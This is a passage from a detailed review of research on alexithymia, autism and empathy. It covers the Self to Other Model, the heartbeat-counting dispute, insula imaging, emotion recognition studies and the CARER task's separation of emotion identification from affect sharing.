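| Theory of mind | evidence of what the person believes and wants | a correction to the estimate from the situation, and information for the switch | the observer assumes that the other person sees things as the observer does |
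| Affective representation system | the emotion suggested by cues and situation | an emotional state in the observer | the observer's feelings are faint or indistinct, whoever they concern |
| Self/other switch | information from theory of mind | attention to the other's state instead of one's own | the observer takes a caught emotion for their own |

The model incorporates the shared-network account by using the same affective representation system for a person's own emotions and other people's. A switch between self and other is set to self by default. According to van Dongen (2020), in *The Empathic Brain of Psychopaths*, the switch needs information from theory of mind to move to other. If it stays on self, the observer experiences only emotional contagion.

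Bird and Viding suggest that people learn in infancy to feel sad at the sight of a sad face. A distressed baby often sees a parent imitate its expression, and after enough repetitions the expression alone can evoke the distress. In an experiment Bird describes, volunteers learned to make particular hand movements in response to abstract shapes, such as splaying their fingers at a yellow star. Afterwards, their brains responded less to a movement and its matching shape when one followed the other, which suggests that both activated the same neurons. If pairing can link even an arbitrary shape to a movement, it could plausibly link a face to a feeling, although the experiment didn't test emotions.

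The woman who feels relieved after her father's death has an even voice and loose shoulders, so the cues suggest relief. The situation understanding system suggests grief, because it uses only the event and a parent's death usually causes grief. Theory of mind can resolve the conflict. The listener remembers that she thought her father was suffering and wanted it to end, and reconsiders the death from her point of view. The estimate changes to relief, and the affective representation system produces some relief in the listener. He recognises this as her feeling if the switch is set to her, but if it is still set to the self, he feels oddly lighter or starts to worry about his own father.

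*Alexithymia and Autistic Traits as Contributing Factors to Empathy Difficulties* (Speyer, Brown and colleagues, 2021) summarises Bird and Viding's model, which places alexithymia in the affective representation system. An alexithymic listener may work out from the facts that the woman is relieved, but the feeling this produces is weak or vague. The model also predicts that this listener will have trouble recognising emotions in general, because people identify others' emotions partly through the feelings those emotions evoke in them.

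In the model, autism affects theory of mind and, through it, the situation understanding system. An autistic listener without alexithymia might therefore miss the woman's relief but fully share the grief he thought she felt. Bird and Viding expect this effect to reduce empathy only when the difficulty with theory of mind is severe.

Psychopathy, a personality type marked by callousness and lack of guilt, would involve a failure at a different step in the model. *Dissecting empathy* characterises it as a problem with resonating with others' emotions. A psychopathic listener would classify the speaker's distress correctly, but this would produce little distress in him. The evidence doesn't fully fit this account, since *Understanding empathy deficits and emotion dysregulation in psychopathy* cites two meta-analyses that found deficits in cognitive empathy too.

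Some findings also blur the boundary between alexithymia and autism. *The empathic brain and its dysfunction in psychiatric populations* reports that alexithymic people were worse than others at attributing mental states to animated triangles, and had less activity in the medial prefrontal cortex while doing so. The task is a standard test of theory of mind. In the model, theory of mind is impaired in autism but not in alexithymia. The alexithymic group may have included people with marked autistic traits. If not, alexithymia affects more parts of the model than Bird and Viding proposed.

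Some experimental evidence supports the switch. Banissy, Edgar and Bird, in *Understanding Individual Variation in Empathy and Empathy Enhancement, 2022-2023*, report that training people to switch attention between themselves and others can change their performance on empathy tasks based on emotional stories. Any benefit may come from reduced personal distress. The results also depended partly on aspects of the participants' alexithymia, as one would expect if the switch acts on whatever feeling the affective representation system supplies.

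The model ends before the observer responds. Speyer and colleagues describe a later account by Sue Fletcher-Watson and Bird that adds a final stage, in which the observer chooses a socially appropriate response. Some autistic people say they feel for others but show too little or too much of it. A listener could therefore fully share the woman's relief and still seem cold to her because he didn't know what to say.

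### Interoception and the heartbeat dispute

Bird and Viding suggest that some people's affective representation system works poorly because their interoception, the sensing of the body's internal state, is poor. Fear and anger both bring a faster heartbeat, tense muscles and changes in breathing. A person who senses these changes only faintly has less information for telling one emotion from another, and would have the same trouble with an emotion that someone else's situation evokes.

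The insula is a plausible source of this problem because it receives signals from inside the body. Valdespino and colleagues describe a study of three groups with different amounts of insula damage, in which people with more damage had more alexithymia. This is better evidence that the insula plays a causal role than a correlation in healthy volunteers would be. But it comes from a single study of alexithymia after injury, and people who have been alexithymic since adolescence may have become so for other reasons.

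Most of the direct evidence on interoception comes from a simpler test. Participants count their heartbeats silently for a set period, without taking their pulse, while equipment records the true number. The score is

1 − |recorded beats − counted beats| ÷ recorded beats,

so a perfect count scores 1. Punit Shah, Bird and colleagues used this test in 2016. People with more alexithymia scored lower, while autistic and non-autistic groups matched for alexithymia scored about the same. This was just what the alexithymia hypothesis predicted.

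But a high score doesn't require feeling any heartbeats. Suppose someone's heart beats 70 times in a minute. If he feels nothing but answers 60 because he knows that hearts beat about once a second, he scores 0.86. If he feels half the beats and counts only those, he scores 0.50. In 2018 Olivier Desmedt, Olivier Luminet and Olivier Corneille told participants to report only the beats they felt and not to estimate, and scores fell sharply. Defenders of the test, including Vivien Ainley and colleagues, have objected to some of the critics' statistical arguments. However, when Desmedt and other colleagues pooled the available studies in 2022, they found almost no relationship between counting scores and alexithymia.

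Poor interoception could still cause alexithymia, because a test that measures guessing can neither support nor refute the idea. The evidence for it now comes mainly from brain damage and from other measures, such as Gaigg, Cornell and Bird's comparison of skin conductance with reported arousal.

### What activity in the insula can show

Bird and colleagues measured changes in blood oxygen and drew a conclusion about feeling. The psychologist Russell Poldrack analysed this kind of step in 2006 and called it reverse inference. How much an active region reveals about a mental process depends on how often the region is active without that process. By Bayes' rule, if F stands for shared feeling and A for activity in the insula,

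P(F | A) = P(A | F) P(F) ÷ [P(A | F) P(F) + P(A | not F) P(not F)].

A researcher might think that a task has a 50% chance of evoking shared feeling, and that the insula is active in 90% of tasks that evoke it. If the insula is also active in 10% of tasks that don't, seeing it active raises the probability to 90%. If it is active in 60% of the tasks that don't, the probability rises only to 60%. These figures are invented, but the second case is probably closer to the truth, because the anterior insula is among the regions that imaging studies of all kinds report most often.

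The insula may be active so often partly because it responds to anything that demands attention. In 2011 André Mouraux, Giandomenico Iannetti and colleagues compared painful stimuli with harmless touches, sounds and flashes of light. Much of the brain's response, including in the insula, was common to all four, and it was larger for stimuli that participants found more striking. A partner's painful shock is more striking than a painless one, so the subtraction in Bird's experiment could have measured this difference.

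People born unable to feel pain present another difficulty. In 2009, Nicolas Danziger and colleagues scanned a group of these people looking at others in pain, and their anterior insula and cingulate responded normally. They could not have been reusing a representation of their own pain, since they had never felt any. Tim Salomons and colleagues later applied sharp mechanical stimuli to two people with the condition. The regions usually associated with pain responded much as they did in other people, even though neither felt pain.

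Supporters of the shared-network account can reply that people who cannot feel pain still know what it is to feel bad. If the anterior insula represents unpleasantness in general, Danziger's participants may have shared the distress of the people in the pictures without sharing their pain. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the account's original claim vaguer.

Anatomy suggests a similar limit. According to Lockwood, the main pathway that carries pain signals from the spinal cord reaches the posterior insula but apparently not the anterior part. Within the insula, only electrical stimulation of the posterior part makes people feel pain or warmth. In an experiment Van Dongen describes, activity in the anterior insula was more closely tied to areas deep in the midbrain when people were in pain themselves. When they watched others in pain, it was more closely tied to the medial prefrontal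 cortex, which helps people think about other minds. The same region can thus take part in different processes at different times.

The overlap also does not reliably extend to pleasure. Lockwood reviews an experiment in which one part of the anterior cingulate tracked the value of rewards that another person would receive but not the value of the participant's own, while the ventral striatum did the reverse. Bird and colleagues studied only pain, so even a secure finding about the insula would be little evidence about whether alexithymic people share joy.

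Given these results, the more alexithymic men in Bird's experiment may instead have found a partner's shock less striking, rather than sharing less of the pain. The two explanations are hard to separate, since a loved one's pain grabs attention partly because it hurts to see. But they seem unlikely to have missed the shock altogether, because they rated it just as unpleasant as the other men did.

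### Dulling one's own pain

Experimenters can avoid much of this difficulty by changing how people feel and checking whether their empathy changes too. In 2015 Markus Rütgen, Lamm and colleagues did this with placebo painkillers. Some of their 102 participants took an inert pill that they believed was an effective painkiller, and the others did not. All of the participants received shocks and saw another person receive shocks.

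The placebo pill reduced participants' own pain. It also made them rate the other person's pain as lower and feel less unpleasantness when witnessing it. Activity in the anterior insula and the middle part of the cingulate cortex fell both when participants were in pain and when they saw someone else in pain. The team then ran a second experiment with 50 people, using naltrexone, a drug that blocks the body's own opioids. Naltrexone cancelled the placebo's effects on both participants' own pain and their empathy. This makes it harder to argue that participants were just giving the answers they thought the experimenters wanted.

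Lamm's group later tested whether the effect was specific to pain. Placebo painkillers also reduced participants' responses to unpleasant touch, on their own skin and on someone else's, but naltrexone did not reverse this. So the placebo seems to dull unpleasant feelings in general and to have an additional opioid effect specific to pain.

This is the strongest evidence that empathy for pain depends on the systems behind one's own pain, and it makes the alexithymia hypothesis more plausible, though it supports it less directly than it might seem to. The placebo made people feel less pain, whereas the more alexithymic volunteers in Kano's balloon experiment reported more. If empathy simply rose and fell with the intensity of one's own pain, alexithymic people should share more of other people's pain, not less. To explain Bird's result, alexithymia would have to interfere with something other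 than intensity, such as awareness of what one is feeling, which the placebo experiments did not manipulate.

### Patterns within the same region

Two experiences can also activate different neurons within the same brain region. Bird and colleagues averaged the signal over four cubes of brain tissue, each containing hundreds of thousands of neurons. That average would rise in both cases even if one set of neurons responded to a man's own pain and a neighbouring set to his partner's. Pattern analysis addresses this by examining how activity is distributed across many cubes. Researchers train a computer program to recognise the distribution that accompanies a given experience, then test it on scans from people not included in the training.

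Anjali Krishnan, Tor Wager and colleagues applied the method in 2016. They gave volunteers painful heat and showed them pictures of injured hands and feet, asking them to imagine the injuries as their own. One pattern distinguished more from less painful heat with 100% accuracy in new people, and another did the same for the pictures. Neither pattern did better than chance at the other's task. If felt and witnessed pain shared one representation, the pattern for felt pain should have had some success with witnessed pain.

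However, the two conditions differed in more than whose pain it was. One used heat on the skin and the other used pictures, and a program that learns to grade heat may rely on brain areas that pictures barely affect. It could therefore miss a smaller shared component. In the same year, Corrado Corradi-Dell'Acqua, Singer and colleagues looked for such a component within the insula and cingulate, and found patterns that were partly common to a person's own experiences and those of others. Some of these patterns were also common to pain, disgust and unfair treatment, which again suggests that the shared element is unpleasantness more than pain.

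Feng Zhou, Benjamin Becker and colleagues, including Wager, reached a more favourable result in 2020. They scanned 238 people as they looked at pictures of injured limbs and of faces in pain. A pattern of brain activity derived from either type of picture could be used to detect pain in the other. These patterns also predicted how much pain people felt from heat applied to their own skin, but did not respond to upsetting, arousing pictures that showed no pain. This counts against the idea that the response to seeing pain is only a form of arousal. But the common pattern appeared most consistently in the middle of the insula, and Bird's measurement came from the front.

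In 2021, Yili Zhao, Lamm and colleagues showed participants clips of people whose faces expressed pain. They told participants that some of these people were really in pain and others were pretending, although actors had performed all the clips. The anterior insula, at the front of the insula, responded more when participants believed that the pain was real, so its activity does not depend only on how striking an expression looks. Bird's experiment has a similar advantage, because any effect had to come from what the coloured arrows meant. But Zhao's result doesn't settle whether the effect in Bird's experiment was shared feeling, since real pain also matters more to an observer than pretended pain.

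The correlation between alexithymia and insula activity still stands after Krishnan's result, but the case for interpreting it as reduced sharing is weaker. Zhou's result partly restores that case, but only for a neighbouring area and for pictures of strangers. A more direct test would take a brain pattern that predicts both felt and witnessed pain and measure it in people with high and low TAS-20 scores while someone close to them receives shocks. If alexithymia impairs affect sharing, the pattern should be weaker in the high scorers. If only their overall response is weaker, attention would be the better explanation.

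## Recognising emotions in faces and voices

In the experiment by Bird and colleagues, a coloured arrow showed each man when his partner was about to be in pain. People rarely get such a clear signal and usually have to work out what someone feels from their face or voice. Many studies have found that people with high alexithymia are worse at this. Alexithymia is therefore not simply knowing what others feel without sharing it, since an alexithymic person who stays unmoved by a friend's relief may not have noticed it.

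### What the Eyes Test measures

Psychologists usually test emotion identification by showing a face and asking which word fits it. The best-known version is the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test (Eyes Test), in which participants see 36 photographs of the area around a person's eyes and choose one of four words for each. *Recognition of facial expressions in autism* (Gehdu, Tsantani and colleagues, 2023) gives one set of choices as serious, ashamed, alarmed or bewildered. A participant who correctly chooses "ashamed" scores a point whether or not they feel any shame themselves, so the score is not evidence for or against affect sharing.

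It is also unclear which part of cognitive empathy the Eyes Test measures. Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues, who published the current version in 2001, intended it as a test of theory of mind. In *Theory of Mind is not Theory of Emotion*, Oakley, Brewer and colleagues (2016) compared it with the Movie for the Assessment of Social Cognition, in which viewers watch a 15-minute film and answer questions about what the characters think, feel and intend. Lower scores on the Eyes Test were associated with alexithymia but not autism, while lower scores on the film test were associated with autism but not alexithymia. Oakley and colleagues concluded that the Eyes Test measures emotion recognition. If they are right, alexithymia may often explain the low Eyes Test scores in autistic groups that researchers have attributed to trouble with theory of mind.

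The test has other weaknesses. Its still photographs show only the eyes, and people with better verbal intelligence tend to score higher. Its items also correlate only weakly with one another. Lo Presti, Di Tella and Adenzato (2026), in *Alexithymia and Social Cognition in the General Population*, gave it to 163 adults and calculated a Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency between items, of 0.49. Researchers usually want at least 0.7. If alpha equals the test's reliability, random error reduces any correlation with the score to √0.49, or 0.7, of its true value, so a true correlation of −0.30 would appear as about −0.21, which a small study could easily miss.

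### Studies up to 2010

Most early researchers used photographs of whole faces. *Alexithymia and the Processing of Emotional Facial Expressions (EFEs)* (Grynberg, Chang and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 24 studies from 1990 to 2010. Twelve of them reported overall accuracy, and ten of those found that people with more alexithymia did worse. Results for single emotions were less consistent. Five of 11 studies found a deficit for sadness, for example, and three of 11 for happiness. None of the studies reported effect sizes, so the reviewers could not say how large the deficit was. They also warned that journals may have published fewer of the studies that found no deficit.

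Alexithymia seemed to matter most when faces were blurred or shown briefly. Kätsyri and colleagues showed blurred and clear faces to people with and without Asperger syndrome. The Asperger group did worse on the most blurred faces, but this difference disappeared after adjustment for alexithymia. In an experiment by Parker and colleagues, people who had more difficulty describing their feelings were worse at detecting negative expressions shown for one second, but not those shown for three.

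Alexithymia is also linked to poorer emotion recognition in conditions other than autism. Seven of the reviewed studies tested patients with conditions including Asperger syndrome, eating disorders, panic disorder and substance abuse. Four found that patients were worse than healthy people at naming expressions, and in the same four, people with more alexithymia did worse. *Emotion recognition deficits in eating disorders are explained by co-occurring alexithymia* (Brewer, Cook and colleagues, 2015) later compared patients with a group matched for alexithymia. Alexithymia predicted recognition, but the symptoms of the eating disorder did not. More recent research has found similar correlations in other conditions. In *Emotion recognition deficits in patients with skin picking disorder*, higher alexithymia scores on the TAS-20 went with poorer recognition of sadness, anger and surprise, but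 not of fear, happiness or disgust.

### Morphed faces

*Alexithymia, not autism, predicts poor recognition of emotional facial expressions* (Cook, Brewer and colleagues, 2013) reports the most influential test of whether alexithymia explains autistic people's difficulty recognising emotions in faces. The researchers recruited 16 autistic and 16 non-autistic adults, screening volunteers so that five people in each group reached the TAS-20 cut-off for alexithymia. The autistic group still had a higher average TAS-20 score (55.6 against 46.9), but the difference was not statistically significant.

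The experimenters blended photographs on a computer. In one series, an angry man called Harold turned in seven steps into a disgusted man called Felix. In another, a disgusted Harold turned into an angry Felix. They blended photographs of two women, Tracie and Maria, in the same way, using surprise and fear. Participants saw each picture for 800 milliseconds before learning whether to name the person or the emotion, so they had to attend to both. The names served as a control, because someone who was inattentive or generally bad with faces should have trouble with names as well as emotions.

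Each participant judged each picture's emotion ten times. Cook and colleagues then fitted a curve to the answers:

P("disgusted") = Φ((x − μ) ÷ σ)

Here x is the percentage of disgust in the picture and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. μ is the percentage of disgust at which a participant answers "disgusted" half the time, so it measures any bias towards one answer. σ measures how imprecise the judgements are. Both groups had an average σ of about 17 or 18 for this pair of emotions. A participant with no bias and a σ of 17 would call a face with 60% disgust "disgusted" 72% of the time. With a σ of 34, this would fall to 62%, which is closer to guessing.

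The two groups did not differ significantly on any measure. Across all 32 people, those with higher TAS-20 scores were less precise at telling disgust from anger (a correlation of 0.522 with σ) and surprise from fear (0.392). They were not biased towards any emotion. Autistic traits, which participants reported on the 50-item Autism Spectrum Quotient, correlated more weakly with σ (0.296 and 0.097), and neither correlation was significant.

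People with more autistic traits also tended to have more alexithymia, so Cook and colleagues entered both into a regression after age, gender and IQ. Alexithymia, entered first, explained an extra 26.7% of the variation in precision for disgust and anger, and 11.7% for surprise and fear. Autistic traits then explained only another 0.8% and 5.1%, and people with more of these traits were, if anything, slightly more precise. When Cook and colleagues entered autistic traits first, alexithymia still explained another 20.5% and 16.6%.

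Neither alexithymia nor autistic traits significantly predicted how precisely people told Harold from Felix or Tracie from Maria. But the correlations between TAS-20 scores and imprecision about identity were 0.271 and 0.279, which are not reliably different from 0.392 in a sample of 32. The experiment therefore gives better evidence that alexithymia affects how people read expressions than that it does not affect how they recognise people.

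### Seeing a difference without understanding it

People might misjudge an expression because they don't see its details or because they don't know what the details mean. To find out which, Cook and colleagues gave the same 32 people a task that didn't require naming emotions. The participants saw two faces, one after the other, and decided whether they were identical. Half the pairs were identical, and the rest differed by 20 percentage points in either expression or identity.

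The experimenters scored this task with a standard measure of sensitivity, d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms). A hit means answering "different" when the pair differs, a false alarm means answering "different" when the pair is identical, and z converts each proportion into standard deviations. Someone who guesses scores zero. Neither alexithymia nor autistic traits predicted how well people detected changes in expression. Cook and colleagues concluded that alexithymic people see expressions normally but have trouble interpreting them.

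The evidence for normal vision is weaker than the evidence for poor interpretation. The average d′ for surprise and fear was only 0.36, or about 57% correct, so alexithymia could not have lowered performance much. The task with disgust and anger was more informative, with an average d′ of 1.13, or about 71% correct. Even on that task, finding no correlation in a sample of 32 people would be compatible with a true correlation of up to about 0.35 in either direction.

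Brain imaging also gives some reason to doubt that early processing of expressions is normal in alexithymia. Grynberg and colleagues describe an experiment by Reker and colleagues in which a sad face appeared for 33 milliseconds before a neutral one covered it, which was meant to keep viewers from noticing the sadness. People with more alexithymia had weaker responses in the fusiform gyrus, which processes faces, and in the amygdala, which helps to process emotional stimuli. These differences remained after adjustment for depression and anxiety. Grynberg and colleagues think they show that alexithymic people form weaker perceptual representations of expressions. Cook's participants had much longer to look, which may have let them compensate for this weakness.

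If the problem does lie in interpretation, it may be because people recognise an emotion partly by feeling some of it, as in the Self to Other Model. Cook and colleagues favour this explanation but did not measure what participants felt.

Another possibility is a weak grasp of emotion words, which participants needed in the first experiment but not in the second. In a study reviewed by Grynberg and colleagues, Montebarocci and colleagues found that alexithymic people were worse at naming expressions even after adjustment for depression and anxiety, but not after adjustment for verbal ability. Cook's adjustment for IQ makes this explanation less likely, though a general IQ score is a crude measure of how well someone distinguishes emotion words. Vocabulary also can't easily explain why people with more alexithymia did worse on every part of a test by Lane and colleagues, including the parts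 without words, such as matching emotional scenes to faces.

A third explanation is that alexithymic people look at the wrong parts of the face. Bird and colleagues found in 2011 that autistic people with more alexithymia looked less at the eyes relative to the mouth. Cook and colleagues doubt that this is the cause, because looking less at the eyes should also make it harder to recognise who someone is. They suggest that alexithymic people may look less at expressions because they can't interpret them. The 2011 finding is also uncertain, because a later study linked reduced looking at the eyes to autistic traits and not to alexithymia.

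### Voices and moving faces

Heaton, Reichenbacher and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring the effects of alexithymia on perception of emotional vocalizations*, asked 20 autistic and 20 non-autistic adults to categorise emotions that speakers expressed in words or in other vocal sounds. The autistic group did worse, and alexithymia explained some but not all of the difference. Alexithymia was also strongly associated with recognition among the non-autistic adults. But the autistic group had more difficulty with acoustically complex sounds, which alexithymia could not explain. Part of their difficulty may therefore come from processing complex sounds rather than from processing emotion specifically.

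People usually see and hear an emotion together. In *Facial emotion recognition in autistic adult females correlates with alexithymia, not autism*, Ola and Gullon-Scott (2020) tested 83 autistic women online with 42 video clips lasting one to three seconds. In each clip, an actor expressed one of 14 emotions through face, gesture and tone of voice while speaking a meaningless phrase. The women chose the right emotion 54.1% of the time, compared with about 7% expected from guessing. Those with higher TAS-20 scores were less accurate (a correlation of −0.27) but no slower. Difficulty identifying feelings and externally oriented thinking were both associated with lower accuracy, while difficulty describing feelings was not. This pattern fits poorly with the idea that alexithymic people only lack the words for emotions.

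The correlation between autistic traits and accuracy was −0.16 and not significant, but the gap between −0.16 and −0.27 is small enough to arise by chance in a sample of this size. Almost all the women had many autistic traits, which also makes any effect of those traits harder to detect. Ola and Gullon-Scott had no non-autistic group, so they could not tell whether autism itself lowers accuracy.

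Gehdu and colleagues compared 66 autistic adults with 66 non-autistic people from the general population, whom they did not match for alexithymia. Participants saw photographs of seven expressions for half a second each, with and without a surgical mask over the mouth and nose. The 46 autistic people with high alexithymia recognised fewer expressions than the comparison group. The 20 with lower alexithymia were not significantly worse than the comparison group, even when the faces were masked. The alexithymia hypothesis predicts this pattern, but a comparison between groups of 20 and 66 has only about a 50% chance of detecting a true difference of half a standard deviation.

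### Anger in moving dots

*Differences Between Autistic and Non-Autistic Adults in the Recognition of Anger* (Keating, Fraser and colleagues, 2021) reports the clearest contrary result. The study compared 31 autistic and 29 non-autistic adults with similar TAS-20 scores (averages of 59.7 and 55.7). Participants watched silent videos in which white dots traced the facial movements of an actor speaking angrily, happily or sadly. The dots moved at 50%, 100% or 150% of the original speed, and the size of the movements varied by the same proportions. Participants rated each face for anger, happiness and sadness from 0 to 10. Their accuracy score was the rating for the correct emotion minus the average of the other two ratings.

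For angry faces at normal speed and size, the autistic group scored 1.48 points lower than the non-autistic group. Autistic traits predicted this score, but alexithymia did not. After adjustment for age, gender, non-verbal reasoning and alexithymia, autistic traits still explained 14.3% of the variation. People with more autistic traits saw as much anger in the angry faces as others did, but also rated the faces as sadder or happier. Non-autistic participants judged anger better when the speed rose from half to normal, while autistic participants improved only when it rose above normal. Autistic people may need stronger movement cues to tell anger from sadness.

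Keating and colleagues had predicted no difference between the groups, and they found one in only one of the 27 combinations of emotion, speed and size. They reached it by breaking down an interaction between diagnosis, emotion, speed and size, which was significant at the 5% level, although their own Bayesian analysis favoured its absence by about 14 to 1. The anger result therefore needs replication, but it has some support from earlier studies, which also found that autistic people have more trouble with anger than with happiness.

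The experiment also did not support the other half of the alexithymia hypothesis. Alexithymia did not predict overall accuracy across the videos, and people above the TAS-20 cut-off were about as accurate as people with low scores. People with more alexithymia gave higher ratings for every emotion, whether or not it was the correct one. Gehdu and colleagues nevertheless cite this experiment as evidence that alexithymia predicts the recognition of moving expressions.

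### Recognition in the general population

Lo Presti and colleagues gave their 163 adults several tests, so the tests can be compared in the same people. Participants took the Eyes Test, watched the film about a Saturday evening and 60 short clips of faces showing one of nine emotions or none, and filled in a questionnaire about their own cognitive and affective empathy. The researchers examined the three parts of the TAS-20 separately, after adjusting for sex and education.

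| Measure | Extra variation explained by alexithymia | Which parts of the TAS-20 predicted it |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes Test | 1.4% | none |
| Moving faces | 0.8% | none |
| Film about social situations | 4.5% | externally oriented thinking (lower scores) |
| Self-reported cognitive empathy | 21.0% | difficulty describing feelings and externally oriented thinking (both lower) |
| Self-reported affective empathy | 15.9% | difficulty describing feelings (lower) and difficulty identifying feelings (higher) |

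Alexithymia predicted what people said about their empathy much better than it predicted how they performed. Since the TAS-20 is also a self-report questionnaire, some people may have described themselves as bad with feelings on both questionnaires. The result for the film is weak because the three parts of the TAS-20 together narrowly missed statistical significance. It also reverses Oakley and colleagues' finding that alexithymia predicted the Eyes Test but not the film.

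Surprisingly, people who had more trouble identifying their own feelings reported more affective empathy. Lo Presti and colleagues suggest that these people may catch others' emotions, or become generally upset, without knowing what they feel. General distress could also have contributed, since TAS-20 scores rise with neuroticism, which the study did not measure.

*Dimensions of Alexithymia and Identification of Emotions in Masked and Unmasked Faces* (Suslow, Kersting and Bodenschatz, 2024) also found no correlation between alexithymia and recognising emotions in faces among 102 healthy adults. Samples like these contain few people with high alexithymia. The average TAS-20 score in Lo Presti's sample was 43.6, and if the scores were normally distributed, only about eight of the 163 people would have reached the cut-off.

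A narrow range of scores weakens correlations, but probably not enough to explain the conflict with Cook's experiment. In a sample with Lo Presti's range, Cook's correlations would shrink to between about 0.25 and 0.35, and a study of 163 people would detect even the smaller of these about 90% of the time. Either Cook's small sample exaggerated the link, or the link appears mainly when expressions are subtle or brief. Lo Presti's clips showed expressions of medium intensity, and participants had no time limit for answering.

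Because these results are so mixed, experimenters who study affect sharing can't assume that alexithymic participants have read the other person correctly or incorrectly. They have to ask participants what they think the other person feels as well as what they feel themselves.

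## Measuring recognition and shared feeling separately

Most empathy experiments compare an observer's feeling with that of the person they are observing, the target. If the two don't match, the observer counts as unempathic, whether he misread the target's emotion or identified it correctly but felt nothing. *Are we really measuring empathy?* (Coll, Viding and colleagues, 2017) argues that describing a group as lacking empathy is therefore too vague, and proposes measuring emotion identification and affect sharing separately.

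*Empathic Accuracy and Cognitive and Affective Empathy in Young Adults* (McKenzie, Russell and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment by Jankowski and Pfeifer that shows why recognition and shared feeling should be measured separately. Autistic and non-autistic adolescents watched actors in a singing contest and rated how proud and how embarrassed each contestant felt. Some contestants sang well but were embarrassed. The autistic viewers saw about as much embarrassment in these contestants as the non-autistic viewers did, but were more likely to think the contestants were also proud. A viewer who then felt a little proud on a contestant's behalf would be responding to the emotion he perceived, but an ordinary measure would count his pride as a failure of empathy.

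Coll and colleagues think that misreading another person's emotion will almost always lower affective empathy, because someone who doesn't know what the other person feels can match it only by luck. A group that has trouble identifying emotions will therefore score low on ordinary measures of affective empathy, even if its members respond fully to whatever emotion they perceive.

### The CARER task

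Santiesteban and Bird put this proposal into practice with the Continuous Affective Rating and Empathic Responses task, or CARER. They first filmed volunteers, called targets, each telling two true stories of about 30 seconds, one about a sad event and one about something routine, such as a journey to work. The targets then watched their own videos and rated how they had felt at each moment while speaking, from 0 (extremely calm) to 10 (extremely upset).

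Researchers can thus compare observers' answers with a real person's account. Bird points out that the film test of theory of mind has no such standard. Its characters are fictional and have no mental states, so the "correct" answers depend on the script or on what most viewers think.

Each observer watched 32 of the videos, half of them sad. In one block of 16, observers rated their own feelings continuously during each video and gave a single rating of the target's feelings afterwards. In the other block, they rated the target during the video and themselves afterwards. The experimenters therefore had continuous and retrospective ratings of both observer and target.

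If T is the target's own rating, O the observer's rating of the target and S the observer's rating of himself or herself, the three scores are:

identification error = T − O

affective-empathy gap = T − S

sharing gap = O − S

A score of zero is a perfect match. Adding and subtracting O shows how the scores are related:

T − S = (T − O) + (O − S)

The affective-empathy gap is the sum of the identification error and the sharing gap, so the same total can arise in different ways. Suppose a target rates her distress at 8. One observer judges it to be 4 and feels distress of 4 himself. Another correctly judges it to be 8 but also feels only 4.

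| Observer | T | O | S | Identification error | Sharing gap | Affective-empathy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreads, shares fully | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Reads correctly, shares little | 8 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

An experiment that recorded only T and S would find these two people equally unempathic.

A small sharing gap doesn't prove that the target's emotion caused the observer's. Someone who arrives in a bad mood and rates his own feeling at 4 all afternoon will have a gap of zero whenever he rates a target at 4. The routine stories help detect this, because he would also rate his feeling at 4 while hearing about a journey to work. Positive and negative scores can also cancel out, so an observer who overrates one target by three points and underrates another by three will have an average error of zero.

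The equation holds exactly only when all the ratings concern the same story. In CARER, an observer rates himself and the target for different stories, both live and retrospectively. For group averages, the equation is therefore an approximation that depends on the two sets of stories being about equally sad.

### Ratings during and after the stories

Santiesteban and Bird tested 21 autistic and 45 non-autistic adults. Nearly two-thirds of each group were women. The autistic group's average TAS-20 score was 64.7, against 43.3 for the non-autistic group, so the researchers adjusted their comparisons for alexithymia. This adjustment is less dependable when the groups' scores overlap so little, with only five autistic participants scoring below 61.

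During the stories, the two groups did not differ significantly in identification, affective empathy or sharing. Afterwards, the autistic participants did worse than the others on identification and affective empathy for the sad stories, but not significantly worse on sharing. The paper's abstract describes all three abilities as intact after adjustment for alexithymia, which does not fit these retrospective results.

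The retrospective averages for sad stories show where the difference in affective empathy came from. The sharing gaps in this table are the affective-empathy gaps minus the identification errors.

| Retrospective score, sad stories | Autistic group | Non-autistic group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification error | 2.69 | 1.11 | 1.58 |
| Sharing gap | 1.89 | 1.49 | 0.40 |
| Affective-empathy gap | 4.58 | 2.60 | 1.98 |

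Misidentification accounts for 1.58 of the 1.98 points, or about 80%. On average, both groups thought the targets were less upset than the targets said they were, and both felt less upset themselves than they thought the targets were. The main difference was that the autistic group underestimated the targets' distress by more.

Santiesteban and Bird suggest that theory of mind explains why this happened only in the retrospective ratings. A live rating depends on quickly reading a face and voice, while a retrospective rating relies more on reflection about what the event meant to the person. This fits the Self to Other Model, in which autism affects theory of mind but not sharing emotions. Poor memory is unlikely to explain it, because the groups were equally good at recalling a story they had just heard.

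The scoring might have contributed, however. Observers gave only one retrospective rating per story, and the researchers compared it with the target's highest rating because observers said they had rated each story at its most emotional point. Any observer who had actually averaged over the whole story would have seemed to underrate the target's emotion.

Autistic traits and alexithymia may also affect different scores. In regressions that included autistic traits, alexithymia and gender, only autistic traits predicted retrospective identification. Gender predicted retrospective sharing, and alexithymia narrowly missed significance (p = 0.065). Its coefficient was 0.04, so a person with 20 more points on the TAS-20 would have a sharing gap about 0.8 points wider. This is the direction the alexithymia hypothesis predicts, but the evidence is weak.

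### Is sharing intact?

A difference that isn't statistically significant may still be real, so Santiesteban and Bird also calculated Bayes factors. Here, the Bayes factor is the probability of the data if the groups differ more on sad stories than on routine ones, divided by the probability of the data if they don't. By convention, a value above 3 is substantial evidence for this difference and a value below 0.33 is substantial evidence against it.

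For retrospective ratings, the Bayes factors were 6.9 for identification and 6.6 for affective empathy. Those for sharing were 0.59 for retrospective ratings and 0.38 for live ones, neither low enough to be substantial evidence against a difference. With even prior odds, a Bayes factor of 0.59 still leaves a 37% probability (0.59 ÷ 1.59) of a difference in retrospective sharing. The live results for identification and affective empathy, at 1.3 and 1.4, were also inconclusive.

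The averages are also imprecise. Retrospective identification and affective-empathy scores correlated at 0.70. Using that correlation, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.40-point difference in sharing is roughly −0.9 to 1.7. Misidentification best explains most of the autistic group's lower affective empathy, but a sharing difference of similar size remains possible.

Subtracting one rating from another makes a difference harder to detect. Shalev, Warrier and colleagues (2022), in *Reexamining empathy in autism*, note that difference scores tend to be less reliable than the scores they come from. If two ratings vary equally, each has reliability r and their correlation is c, then the reliability of the difference is

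(r − c) ÷ (1 − c).

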